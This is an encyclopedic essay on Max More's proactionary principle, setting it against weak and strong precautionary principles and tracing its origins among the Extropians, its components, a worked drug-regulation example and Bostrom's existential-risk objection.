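# The proactionary principle and caution about advanced AI

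## The Extropians and the precautionary principle before 2004

The proactionary principle is a rule for deciding when a society may restrict a new technology. Drafted by the philosopher Max More in 2004, it presumes that people are free to innovate and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to stop them. More belonged to the Extropians, a movement that hoped technology would end ageing, sharpen the human mind and carry people into space. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known advocates of halting the most capable AI, argued with More on the Extropians' mailing list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes both as among the list's most influential members. Part of the explanation for how one small circle produced both a charter for free innovation and a campaign to stop a technology is the charter's purpose, which was to oppose the precautionary principle.

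### From the Vorsorgeprinzip to Wingspread

The precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger versions, is the rule that a possible serious harm justifies protective measures before scientists have established the harm. It began as the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* (roughly "foresight principle"). *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), a study for the European Parliament's research service, traces it to the drafting of air-pollution law in the 1970s. Sweden had a similar rule slightly earlier. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969 allowed the authorities to impose protective measures or a ban without showing that a particular harm would occur, as long as the risk was not too remote.

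German lawyers distinguish precaution from ordinary danger prevention, according to *Precautionary principle*, a page from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. Danger prevention applies when damage is reasonably probable. Precaution lets the state act sooner, on plausible or serious signs of a risk. The polluter must then refute those signs, so the German version already shifted some of the burden of proof. The state's response has to be proportionate, and it may go no further than gathering information.

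The worry that precaution could stifle innovation is also older than More's principle. In *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle*, O'Riordan and Cameron (1994) listed six basic concepts of the precautionary principle, one of which placed the burden of proof on those who propose change. They warned that formal duties of care, combined with strict liability for unforeseen damage, could "throttle invention, imagination and growth", though they thought creative use of the same duties might encourage invention.

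In June 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted the version of the precautionary principle that most later treaties follow, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This double negative removes one excuse for delay but does not require any particular action. Ahteensuu (2022) points out in *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle* that it does not make uncertainty a justification for acting either.

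In January 1998 a group of 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a more demanding version of the principle. Their statement appears in full in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from the Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened them. The group held that people should take precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, even if some causes and effects remain unproven, and that the burden of proof should fall on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". They thought that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove the damage afterwards.

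### Weak and strong forms

The Rio Declaration is the usual example of a weak precautionary principle, and the Wingspread Statement of a strong one. They differ on three features, which are broadly the ones More used to sort versions of the principle in *The Proactionary Principle* in 2004.

| Feature | Rio, 1992 (weak) | Wingspread, 1998 (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| How bad the harm must be | Serious or irreversible | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
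| Cost of the measures | Must be cost-effective | No condition |
| Burden of proof | Regulators may act without full proof of harm; the proponent has nothing to prove | The proponent must show that the activity is safe |

"Cost-effective" is a narrower condition than it sounds. In Bourguignon's glossary, a cost-effectiveness analysis starts with an acceptable level of risk and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. It need not count the benefits people lose by giving up the technology. Ahteensuu and others read Rio as inviting a fuller weighing of costs and benefits. If the narrow reading is right, More's complaint that precaution ignores opportunity cost (the benefits given up when a technology is delayed or abandoned) is partly justified even against the weak form.

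Regulators work with incomplete evidence, so they will sometimes ban something harmless or allow something harmful. The burden of proof affects how often they make each mistake. Requiring opponents to prove harm lets more harmful products through, while requiring proponents to prove safety keeps more harmless ones off the market. How much proof is enough is a separate question, and the two sides have often misunderstood each other on it. Ahteensuu objects that a total reversal of the burden is impossible to satisfy, because nobody can show that an activity has no harmful effects of any kind, including kinds nobody has thought of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats that reading as a misconception, because the proponent has to show safety only up to some threshold, as the opponent previously had to show harm.

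The extreme reading had some basis in what advocates and officials said. The Wingspread convenors wrote that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". Ahteensuu cites a case from the debate on genetically modified (GM) crops in which the Austrian minister in charge demanded on television that any risk be excluded.

Ahteensuu would drop the labels "weak" and "strong". Writers have used at least four criteria to distinguish them, including whether precaution is optional or mandatory, and a rule can be strict on one criterion and lenient on another. The European Commission's 2000 guidance, for example, is hard to classify as simply weak or strong. By the OECD's account, it rules out aiming for zero risk, calls for an examination of costs and benefits, and calls on regulators to decide who must produce the missing evidence. Max More recognised that the versions differed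 but judged them all inadequate. Several of the criticisms in his draft fit Wingspread much better than Rio.

### The Extropians and their principles

The Extropians were an early and exuberant branch of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Their name comes from "extropy", which More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. More, an Englishman who had changed his surname from O'Connor, was president of the Extropy Institute, a non-profit that ran conferences from 1994. A reporter for The Observer (1995) found that the group had T-shirts, a greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a handshake that ended with both people reaching for the sky.

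Much of the argument took place on the mailing list. *A double feature on the Extropians* describes the group as techno-optimist and libertarian, with prominent members including Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

By 1998 More's charter for the movement was in version 3.0 and had seven principles. The first was perpetual progress, called "boundless expansion" in the 1995 version. It meant seeking more intelligence, an indefinite lifespan and the removal of political, cultural, biological and psychological limits, with no end point. Another was practical optimism, formerly "dynamic optimism", which meant acting on positive expectations rather than blind faith or pessimism. More proposed the new name on the list that September, after a member reported that some people disliked "dynamic".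 In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) wanted a word that suggested critical rather than mindless optimism.

In the charter, More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but in the same sentence he refused to "stifle evolutionary advancement". His scheme gave nobody the authority to enforce caution. He rejected coercion even for the "good of the whole", and he doubted that any group of experts could understand an economy and society well enough to direct them. He was mostly thinking of people who experiment on their own bodies, and he believed they should weigh the risks themselves and answer for the results. That is a good argument about an untested life-extension drug, because the person who runs the risk also hopes to gain, but it is much weaker when an experiment endangers bystanders. The charter has little about bystanders beyond a remark that ideas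 should be open to trial "with the consent of those involved".

### "Dynamic optimism" on the mailing list, 1999

Yudkowsky, then nineteen, attacked the principle of dynamic optimism in a thread about the Singularity, the expected moment when technology produces minds greater than human ones. "Screw dynamic optimism," he wrote on 18 January 1999. "The future isn't a playground, it's a minefield." He argued that new technologies are always put to military use, and that progress keeps making it easier to wipe out human life. In *Dynamic optimism*, More (1999) quoted the message and asked Yudkowsky to read the principle before dismissing it. More wrote that he only wanted to keep the record straight, and that the principle did not imply a future without "dangers, problems, or challenges".

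Yudkowsky's answer, *Re: Dynamic optimism* (1999), went out about half an hour later. By then he had the text, and he picked out one sentence, which said that Extropians acknowledge problems but "do not allow them to dominate our thinking and our direction". Yudkowsky thought that problems should dominate, that survival and the Singularity came first, and that planning a good society could wait. He also claimed that negative states of mind bring out a higher order of intelligence than positive ones. "Someone has to keep track of the threats," he added. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg disputed the psychology in his own reply, also headed *Re: Dynamic optimism* (1999). He thought that good and bad moods bring out different kinds of intelligence, suited to different problems.

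More was right about what his principle claimed, but Yudkowsky had found a real disagreement about how much attention people should give the dangers. That December, in *Re: optimism in the mass media* (1999), More also warned list members that enthusiasm could become unrealistic and even dogmatic, citing people who expected to live indefinitely but did nothing to improve their chances. He was worried that such people were complacent about their own deaths, whereas Yudkowsky was thinking about the death of everyone.

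Yudkowsky's case for halting AI came years after this exchange. At the time, in the same message as the minefield, he wrote that blind panic kills even faster than blind enthusiasm, and he counted the Singularity among the first things to work for.

### Biotechnology and the Vital Progress Summit

The proactionary principle grew out of a dispute about biotechnology rather than AI, in a field where the precautionary principle already had legal force. The European Union's 2001 directive on releasing GM organisms is based on the precautionary principle, as Ahteensuu notes, and the Cartagena Protocol of 2000 lets a country refuse imports of living modified organisms while the science is unsettled. Max More thought wide use of such rules would be disastrous for countries that needed GM crops or pesticides to feed their people.

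The precautionary principle was new in the United States and spreading. The Science and Environmental Health Network recalled that it had been "virtually unknown" there six years earlier. By December 2001 *The New York Times Magazine* had listed it among the most influential ideas of the year, and San Francisco adopted it in June 2003.

Life extension was a more personal matter, since many Extropians hoped to live long enough to benefit. The Extropy Institute devoted its 1999 conference in Berkeley to ageing research and genetic engineering. For its 2001 conference it drew up a list of opponents, which appears in its *Conferences & Summits*. The list included the bioethicist Daniel Callahan, for wanting to make longevity research "socially despicable", and Prince Charles, for his remarks on genetically engineered food. It also included the computer scientist Bill Joy, whom the institute accused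 of wanting to stop altering genes even where that might save a child from incurable cancer. The list gives the institute's version of its opponents' views, but it shows fairly well where the institute thought the threat came from.

The 2001 conference also had a panel on AI, called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence", with Yudkowsky and Sandberg among the speakers. In its introduction, the institute conceded that AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology all "have dangers". But the panellists treated superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a design problem. Its regulation was not yet seriously contested, so a principle about when to permit restrictions applied more obviously to embryos and crops.

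The immediate provocation was *Beyond Therapy*, an October 2003 report by the President's Council on Bioethics on the use of biotechnology for purposes other than healing. President George W. Bush had appointed the council, which was chaired by the conservative bioethicist Leon Kass. The IEET, a transhumanist think tank that was openly partisan on the matter, noted that the council had already recommended a permanent ban on human reproductive cloning.

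The Extropy Institute replied with the Vital Progress Summit, an online debate that ran from 15 to 29 February 2004. Natasha Vita-More, by then the institute's president, chaired it. Its targets were the council's report and the use of the precautionary principle by "anti-biotech activists and Luddites" (Extropy Institute, 2004). Environmental campaigners worried about unproven harms, and a rule about evidence and burdens of proof at least addresses that concern. But the council was asking, among other things, whether some of the ends of enhancement were worth pursuing, which such a rule cannot settle.

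Vita-More and More were both keynote speakers. The others came largely from biology and medicine:

- Aubrey de Grey, who studied ageing at Cambridge
- Roy Walford, a pathologist at UCLA and author of *Maximum Life Span*
- Gregory Stock, who directed a UCLA programme on medicine, technology and society
- Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton
- Michael West, head of the company Advanced Cell Technology
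- Robert Freitas, author of *Nanomedicine*
- Michael Shapiro, a law professor at the University of Southern California
- Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the magazine *Reason*
- Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology
- Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist
- Marvin Minsky of MIT

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom was among the keynote speakers. The speakers were aware of the dangers of technology. Kurzweil (2004) opened his *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* by calling technology a double-edged sword that empowers "both our creative and destructive natures".

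More later described the proactionary principle as emerging from the summit's critical discussion of precaution. But on 14 February, the day before the debate opened, the Extropy Institute had already announced in its *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004) that the summit would deliver a "ProActionary Statement". More (2003) had also offered "proaction" in *Principles of Extropy* as another name for practical optimism, the attitude that Yudkowsky had mocked under its older name. After the summit, More drew on the keynotes and the discussion to write the principle, and the institute posted it as version 1.0, a draft for public comment.

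## What Max More's principle says, 2004 to 2008

More had published version 1.0 of the proactionary principle by May 2004. In its short opening paragraph, he called people's freedom to innovate "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". He concluded that anyone proposing a restriction should judge risks by the available science rather than by popular perception, account for the losses the restriction would cause, including missed opportunities, and favour measures in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. A list of components and a long attack on the precautionary principle followed. More kept revising the components until 2013.

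### Six charges against precaution

According to More, the precautionary principle serves people badly by:

1. assuming the worst about a new technology, while assuming that nothing disastrous follows from doing without it
2. distracting people from established dangers, especially natural ones
3. assuming that restrictions never do any harm themselves
4. ignoring the benefits of technology and favouring nature over humanity
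5. shifting the burden of proof onto innovators and casting them as reckless
6. departing from the common law, under which people are liable for the injuries they cause

More aimed these charges at every version of the principle, but some apply only to the strong form.

The complaint about the burden of proof is the clearest example, since Rio puts no such burden on the proponent. Similarly, in his complaint about the common law, More compared precaution to a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops an activity before a full trial, except that no court is involved and nobody is held responsible for the damage it does. The comparison fits a rule that halts activities in advance, but Rio does not require anyone to halt anything.

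The charge about worst cases also fits Wingspread better than Rio, because Rio requires a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends the precautionary principle, made this reply to later critics in *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*. The reply is fair, but officials still have to decide what counts as a threat, and they can easily find one by imagining the worst case.

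More's points about harmful restrictions and neglected benefits have some force against both forms. He argued that richer nations are healthier, so rules that hold back an economy will eventually cause deaths. In *The Perils of Precaution*, More (2010) roughly estimated one extra death for every $7.25 million of regulatory cost, though he admitted that precise numbers are hard to establish. He also described how Peruvian officials, citing claims that chlorinated water causes cancer, stopped chlorinating the supply in many parts of the country. Cholera returned between 1991 and 1996, and 6,000 Peruvians died. More acknowledged that the water system was already deteriorating. The case is good evidence that a precaution can kill, but regulators following Rio could have weighed cholera against a doubtful cancer risk and kept the chlorine. Regulators following Wingspread would have had less reason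 to compare the two risks.

The rest of More's case is mostly a criticism of how people use the precautionary principle. In a lecture of July 2005, More (2006) conceded that the principle does not explicitly favour nature over humanity, but said that people apply it with that bias. His evidence was that activists worry about synthetic chemicals when, as the biochemist Bruce Ames had shown, nearly all human exposure to dangerous chemicals comes from natural ones. That may be a good reason to distrust the activists' priorities, but a regulator could apply either form of the principle without sharing them.

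More also presented the precautionary principle somewhat unfairly. Beside the Wingspread Statement he printed an unsourced "alternative formulation", under which society would permit no new technology until scientists had proved that it would do no harm. The wording is close to a summary in *Better Never?* (Kazman 2003), an essay that More cites elsewhere in the same document. Sam Kazman, a critic of the principle and a lawyer at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, saw very little practical difference between its weak and strong forms and thought that both put the burden on the innovator.

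The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, himself a critic of precaution, distinguished more sharply between versions of the principle. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* he wrote that no reasonable person could object to the weakest versions, while the strongest would require rethinking regulation altogether. By 2010 More partly agreed. He granted that the most modest form, which only advises against waiting for scientific certainty, is "entirely reasonable", but he objected that it gives almost no guidance, since people are just as uncertain about the effects of a ban as about the effects of a technology. This is a different criticism of Rio from his earlier charge of bias, and a better one.

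The strong form has defenders. *Out There No One Has a Right to Die*, a 2026 paper on space travel, places the burden of proof on those who want to explore and settle space, who would have to show "scientifically and conclusively" that the dangers can be overcome. Most of More's charges would apply to the paper's position.

### From seven components to ten

Max More compared his principle to a set of Russian dolls, with a short statement on the outside and more detailed components inside. The number and content of the components changed as follows.

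| Version | Components | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2004 | 7 | First draft for public comment |
| 1.2, 29 July 2005 | 10 | Adds openness, simplicity and a later review of each decision |
| Draft of 8 November 2005 | 10 | Adds respect for people's different tradeoffs; merges two components on priorities |
| March 2008 | 10 | Restrictions to be as narrow as possible; reviews to come soon enough for correction |
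| 2013 | 5 | Condenses the list; adds liability and restitution |

In version 1.2, More listed ten principles, although he introduced them as "nine component principles". The more important change was in the opening paragraph. In 2004 the duties arose only "when restrictive measures are proposed", so the principle placed no duties on someone developing a technology. From July 2005 they applied to everyone "considering whether and how to develop, deploy, or restrict new technologies". A company planning to release a product now had to assess its risks by the same open and objective process as a regulator planning to stop it.

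That November, More sent what he called an almost-final version of the principle to the Extropians' mailing list and asked for comments. He was halfway through writing a book centred on it. The draft titled each component with an imperative, such as "Be Comprehensive", and the titles are close to those he used in 2008.

### The components of March 2008

The first of the ten components in More's 2008 version is "Guard the Freedom to Innovate". Anyone who proposes restricting a new technology has the burden of proof, and decision-makers should examine every proposed measure closely. If the evidence is inconclusive, the technology goes ahead. More did not specify how strong the evidence for a restriction must be, so the burden could be light or nearly impossible to meet. In the 2005 lecture, he said the principle was not inherently biased against either innovation or caution. This is hard to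 reconcile with the first component, because its burden of proof favors innovation when the evidence is inconclusive.

Under "Use Best Objective Methods", people should make decisions through an explicit, structured procedure, base their forecasts on science rather than on "emotionally shaped perceptions", and publish how they made them. They should also choose disinterested experts and have review panels audit the process. More especially favoured the devil's advocate procedure, in which an organisation appoints someone to prepare and present the case against its own plan. This advice is as useful against reckless product launches as against needless bans. In More (2006), *Proactionary Nano-Policy*, the published text of the lecture, he complained that almost nobody in companies or government uses the procedure.

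Under "Be Comprehensive", decision-makers should consider all reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing. They should estimate the opportunity cost of giving up the technology and ask what people would use instead, since the substitute may be worse. They should also consider effects that are delayed, widely spread or produced by several factors interacting, not just those that are immediate and concentrated. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2007), thought More's whole discussion rested on an appreciation of opportunity cost. Opportunity cost includes progress that people never see because someone prevented it, which counts as much as the losses they do see.

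"Embrace Input" obliges decision-makers to consider everyone the decision may affect and to hear from them or their legitimate representatives, but it gives nobody a veto. "Simplify" tells decision-makers to use methods no more complex than the other components require. This is a useful limit, because those components call for forecasts, audits, panels and systems thinking.

"Prioritize and Triage" covers how to choose among measures against unwanted side effects. Within reasonable limits, non-lethal threats to human health come before threats confined to the environment. Immediate threats come before remote ones, and proven threats before hypothetical ones. Decision-makers should prefer the measure with the highest expected value (its benefit weighted by the probability of obtaining it). More added that they would do this by giving priority to more certain threats, irreversible or persistent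 impacts, and proposals that the available resources can deliver. He dropped an earlier clause that put risks to "human and other intelligent life" above risks to other species. The 2008 list therefore ranks non-lethal threats to people explicitly, but readers must infer where lethal ones rank.

Under the proportionality test, "Apply Measures Proportionally", decision-makers may consider a restriction only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". If the activity also has benefits, they discount the harm according to how feasibly people could adapt to it. Any restriction that still seems justified must match the extent of the probable effects. Since 2008 it must also apply "as narrowly as possible consistent with being effective", which rules out both a sweeping ban where a limited one would work and a token measure that achieves nothing.

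The first condition of this test is the most consequential part of the list. More required harm to be significantly probable as well as severe, but he put no number on "significant". The certain death of a thousand people clearly passes the test, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million may not, although the expected toll is a thousand deaths in both cases. In his opening paragraphs of 2004 and 2005, More told people to favour measures proportionate to "the probability and magnitude of impacts", which most naturally means that a very large magnitude can make up for a small probability. A decision-maker who followed the opening paragraph could therefore restrict things that this test would not justify restricting.

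Under "Respect Diversity in Values", decision-makers should let people make their own reasonable, informed tradeoffs whenever feasible. More's favourite example was a poor country that accepts some pollution in return for growth, as richer countries did decades earlier. The component is most useful where each person or community can choose separately, and helps little where one group's choice imposes a risk on another.

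The "Treat Symmetrically" component means treating a technological risk the same way as a natural risk of the same size. Max More later used crop breeding as an example of the failure to do this. For half a century, breeders had exposed plants to radiation or toxic chemicals to produce random mutations, and by his account they had brought between one and two thousand such varieties to market with almost no regulation. Gene-spliced crops, which he considered more precise and predictable, were heavily regulated. A regulator following this component would test a new plant according to its likely hazards, whatever method the breeder had used.

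The last component, "Revisit and Refresh", requires a trigger that makes decision-makers review the decision. In 2005 More wanted the review to come late enough for conditions to have changed significantly. In 2008 he added that it must come "soon enough to take effective and affordable corrective action". The 2005 wording would have allowed a review after the damage had become irreparable. The component covers permissions as well as bans, so permission given to a technology for lack of evidence is not permanent.

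### A drug that saves 2,000 people and kills 200

An invented case shows how the components work together. Suppose a disease strikes 100,000 people a year and kills 5,000 of them. A new drug would save 2,000 of those 5,000, but in the trials 1 patient in 500 died of liver failure, which would mean 200 deaths a year if all 100,000 took the drug. Doctors suspect the drug but have not established how it could damage the liver. Four out of five of the patients who died of liver failure had weak livers to begin with, as do 5,000 of the 100,000 people who get the disease each year.

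Under a strong precautionary rule like Wingspread's, the suspicion is enough to justify protective measures. The manufacturer must show that the drug is safe, which it cannot do because patients died in its trials. If the regulators interpret "safe" strictly, they will keep the drug off the market until someone explains the liver failures and finds a way to prevent them. Each year of waiting prevents 200 deaths but allows 2,000 others, which the rule does not require the regulators to count.

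Under More's components, the regulators must justify any restriction. They can do so in part, because death is severe and a rate of 1 in 500 is plausibly significant, so they may consider limits on the drug. They must then count the patients who would die if the drug were banned, and treat a death from the disease as equal to a death from the drug. They must also look for the narrowest effective measure, which points to limiting the drug for patients with weak livers, since it would save about 100 of them a year and kill 160.

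| Decision | Saved from the disease | Killed by the drug | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the drug off the market | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell it to everyone | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Sell it except to patients with weak livers | 1,900 | 40 | 1,860 |

The regulators would therefore approve the drug, exclude patients with weak livers, and tell everyone else about the remaining risk so they can decide for themselves. They would also set a date to review the results, perhaps after the first year. More used a similar example in his chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), where he observed that a drug that causes birth defects may greatly benefit people who are not pregnant.

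This result is somewhat unfair to precaution. The Wingspread group called for precautionary measures, which need not mean a ban, and a regulator who required proof of safety only up to some threshold might reach the same decision as More. The group was also thinking mainly of pollution and its victims, whereas these patients stand to gain from the risk they take. Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would put the burden of proof on the proponent only where the harm could be systemic and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. Liver failure in individual patients is a localised harm, so someone who accepts Taleb's version of the principle could leave this drug to ordinary medical judgement.

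Ordinary medical judgement is itself fairly precautionary, though. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, a 2025 paper, describes how doctors tend to want more evidence before recommending a treatment than before recommending none, following the maxim "first do no harm". In More's view, the practices of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were the most formidable example of precaution in America. His 2005 lecture attributed its caution to its staff's incentives. If they approve a drug that deforms children, as happened elsewhere with thalidomide, the press will attack them and they may lose their jobs, but hardly anyone will know if they block a drug that would have saved lives. In the invented case, the families of the 200 people killed by the drug would know what had happened, but nobody could identify the 2,000 people it would have saved.

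More also used a real case, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in children. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in 1999, after nine months on the market, because doctors suspected that it slightly raised the risk of bowel obstruction. More cited a later estimate of at most one extra case in 32,000 vaccinated infants, and compared it with 600,000 deaths a year from rotavirus worldwide. He concluded that the withdrawal had killed "millions of children" in the developing world. That is too high, or at least unproven. Five years without a vaccine at 600,000 deaths a year comes to 3 million, and the vaccine would have had to reach and protect most of the world's infants almost at once to prevent most of those deaths. His comparison still strongly favours the vaccine in poor countries. The choice was less one-sided in the United States, where he counted 55,000 hospital stays a year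 from rotavirus and doctors can usually treat a bowel obstruction. Making one decision for the whole world was probably a mistake, which is the point of his component on diversity of values.

Suppose the invented case is changed so that no patient in the trials died, and the only warning was an ambiguous result in mice. More would call this a hypothetical risk and allow the drug, with a review later. A strict Wingspread regulator would still ask the manufacturer to disprove the danger. Here the disagreement comes only from the burden of proof, since neither side has figures to compare. Suppose instead that the 200 deaths were among people who never took the drug, because residues of it got into drinking water. The totals are unchanged, but the victims gain nothing and have made no informed tradeoff. Under More's components, they would get a hearing and a place in the calculation, but many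 people would think they deserve more than that.

### Immediate, certain or irreversible

More's rules for setting priorities can conflict. Suppose a town can afford only one of two measures. The first would stop a food additive that is almost certain to make 500 people ill this year. The second would remove a 5% chance that an industrial solvent will permanently ruin the town's groundwater in thirty years. The additive is the more immediate and more certain threat, but the damage to the groundwater would be irreversible. More told decision-makers to give priority to all of these features and supplied no rule for when they conflict.

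One solution is to treat the order of his list as a ranking, since he introduced it with the words "prioritize decision criteria as follows". Immediacy comes before irreversibility in that list, so the town should deal with the additive first. But the town should then also deal with a trivial threat due this year before a permanent catastrophe due in thirty years, and More probably did not intend this.

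Comparing expected values is more sensible. If the town judges losing its groundwater to be as bad as 20,000 cases of illness, a 5% chance of losing it counts as 1,000 cases, and the solvent is the more urgent problem. However, More told decision-makers to find the highest expected value "by giving priority to more certain over less certain threats". An expected value already includes the probability, so giving extra priority to more certain threats counts the probability twice and pushes the town back towards treating the additive as more urgent.

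A reader of Caplan's post, signing as "conchis", noticed something close to this in 2007 and suggested adding "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal) to the priorities, because without it they could be "dangerously misleading". The addition would make each rule true but would not settle the town's choice, because other things are not equal there. More's later writing does not settle it either. In *The Perils of Precaution* he complained that precautionary rules leave "irreversible" undefined, that people can reverse most environmental changes at a price, and that even a truly irreversible change may not matter much. These points are reasonable, but they apply equally to his own list, which gives priority to irreversible impacts without defining them. For a danger that is remote, uncertain and permanent, the verdict therefore depends on how the reader defines "irreversible".

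### Learning by acting

More's deepest objection to demanding proof of safety was that people usually have to use a technology to find out what it does. In *Caution and the Way Forward*, More (2004) argued that the precautionary principle would stop progress until there is proof of safety, even though "we cannot provide proof of safety for anything without trying it out". If both claims are right, a strict precautionary rule can never be satisfied, because it forbids the only activity that could produce the evidence it requires.

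In version 1.2 More called the alternative "learning by acting", which he meant as an addition to anticipating problems. In the 2005 lecture he described precaution as a rationalist view of discovery, in which people sit in an armchair and think their way to the best decision, and contrasted it with the empiricist view that they must try things and observe the results. He later described the empiricist approach as "looking while leaping", a phrase he borrowed from the organisational theorist Karl Weick.

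More took many of his examples from medicine. Doctors discovered some blood groups only by giving transfusions, and some early researchers died before anyone had worked out safe doses of X-rays. Kazman had used the history of radiation in the same way, writing that a precautionary rule would have stopped Marie and Pierre Curie's work at the outset and might still be blocking it, since nobody knows everything about radiation even now.

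More thought that people could learn by acting and still use safeguards. He believed that the FDA had set gene therapy back by years with its response to a patient's death in a University of Pennsylvania trial in 1999. He would have preferred that the research continue with stricter informed consent or extra protections in the trials. In 2013 he suggested that "limited experiments may be better than universal prohibition".

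Limited experiments also weaken the argument that precaution is self-defeating. Drug companies test a compound on animals, then on a few volunteers, and then on thousands of patients, and each stage yields evidence about whether the next is safe enough. A strong precautionary rule could be satisfied if it allowed such stages. In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) describe the practical choice as either acting and fixing problems along the way or anticipating and resolving them before acting. Which is better depends largely on whether people will notice a mistake in time and be able to undo it. The early X-ray injuries were visible and affected a small number of people, so doctors were able to learn from them.

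### Remedy, prohibition and the common law

More expected mistakes, and he observed that most uses of technology have bad effects along with good ones. In 2004 he wrote that the proactionary principle handles such mixed effects "through compensation and remediation instead of prohibition". If a factory's process pollutes a river, for example, the owners should pay for the damage and clean it up, and the process can continue. In the 2005 lecture, More listed other ways to influence a technology without restricting it by law, including industry standards, self-regulation, public report cards on companies, and pressure from socially responsible investment funds. He also doubted that regulation would work against some of the worst uses, because terrorists would not submit nanotechnology weapons to the FDA for approval.

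*A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks*, a 2025 paper, classes the principle as a form of laissez-faire, under which researchers and companies can proceed without restraint until a sufficiently serious risk emerges. This is a roughly accurate description of the principle's starting position, but it leaves out the demanding assessments that More expected of developers after 2005. He named no institution to enforce them, however. The description also makes him sound more absolute than he was, since he wrote in 2010, "The point here is not that precautionary restrictions are never justified."

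For compensation he relied on the common law, which English and American judges have built up case by case. He summarised it as making people liable for the injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was, and cited Kazman's essay for the details. In everyday activities people are liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. In ultra-hazardous activities they are strictly liable, meaning they must pay for any injury they cause, however careful they were. In Kazman's comparison, the owner of a dog that has never bitten anyone is not liable for its first bite, but someone who walks a lion down the street is liable for any injury it causes.

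Stephen Gordon, a reader of the life-extension site Fight Aging!, connected the common-law argument in More's first version with a well-known test of negligence. In a case of 1947, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of preventing an accident, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

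This test, applied loosely to the invented drug and counting lives instead of dollars, gives the same answer as More's components. Withdrawing the drug would lead to 2,000 deaths and prevent an expected 200, so selling it is reasonable. Withholding it from patients with weak livers would lead to 100 deaths and prevent 160, so failing to exclude those patients would be negligent. Gordon cautioned that the formula is only a framework for argument, because people disagree about the values to put into it.

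However, the common law tradition that More appealed to also allows prohibition in advance. As Kazman explained, a court can stop an activity before anyone gets hurt, and it has most reason to do so when compensation could not repair the injury. The applicant must meet a high standard of proof, which agrees with More's view of who should have the burden of proof. The applicant is also responsible for the damage the injunction causes if the case later fails.

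Liability also has well-known weaknesses. It deters a company only if victims can show who injured them and the company has enough money to pay. Showing who caused an injury is hard when a disease takes decades to appear and has many possible causes, and the Wingspread group did not want to leave that burden to victims. In *Transforming American Law to Promote Preservation of the Earth*, Guth (2006) argued that the common law should change where it conflicts with precaution, because it accepts environmental destruction as a by-product of economic growth.

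None of More's ten 2008 components mentions liability, which had appeared only in the essay text surrounding his earlier lists. He added it to the principle in 2013, when he condensed the ten components into five. Under the new version of the proportionality test, "Make Response and Restitution Proportionate", the producer of a harmful technology would be liable, or the user if the user was responsible, and would have to compensate the victims "swiftly". The rest of the test was nearly the same as in 2008 and still required both significant probability and severity before anyone considers a restriction.

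## The objection from extinction, 2002 to 2005

Compensation and learning by acting both require survivors. When early X-ray researchers died, other doctors learned from their injuries, and when a factory poisons a river, the people downstream can sue. In *Existential Risks* (2002), published two years before More drafted the proactionary principle, Nick Bostrom described disasters that would leave nobody to learn or to sue. He argued that people cannot manage such risks by the methods that work for other dangers. In November 2005, Yudkowsky made a similar argument against More's principle on the Extropians' mailing list.

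### Bostrom's classification of risks

Bostrom classified risks by scope, meaning the size of the group in danger, and by intensity, meaning how badly each member would suffer. People can recover from an endurable harm or cope with it, whereas a terminal one kills or irreversibly cripples them. Bostrom illustrated the combinations as follows.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
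| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition extends it beyond extinction to a permanent worldwide tyranny and to a permanent failure to develop technology, which he called "technological arrest". He thought that without technology humanity had no chance at all of avoiding existential disaster, so someone who took his category seriously could not simply oppose technology. More took a similar view in 2005, when he wrote that the risks of stagnation are at least as real as those of progress.

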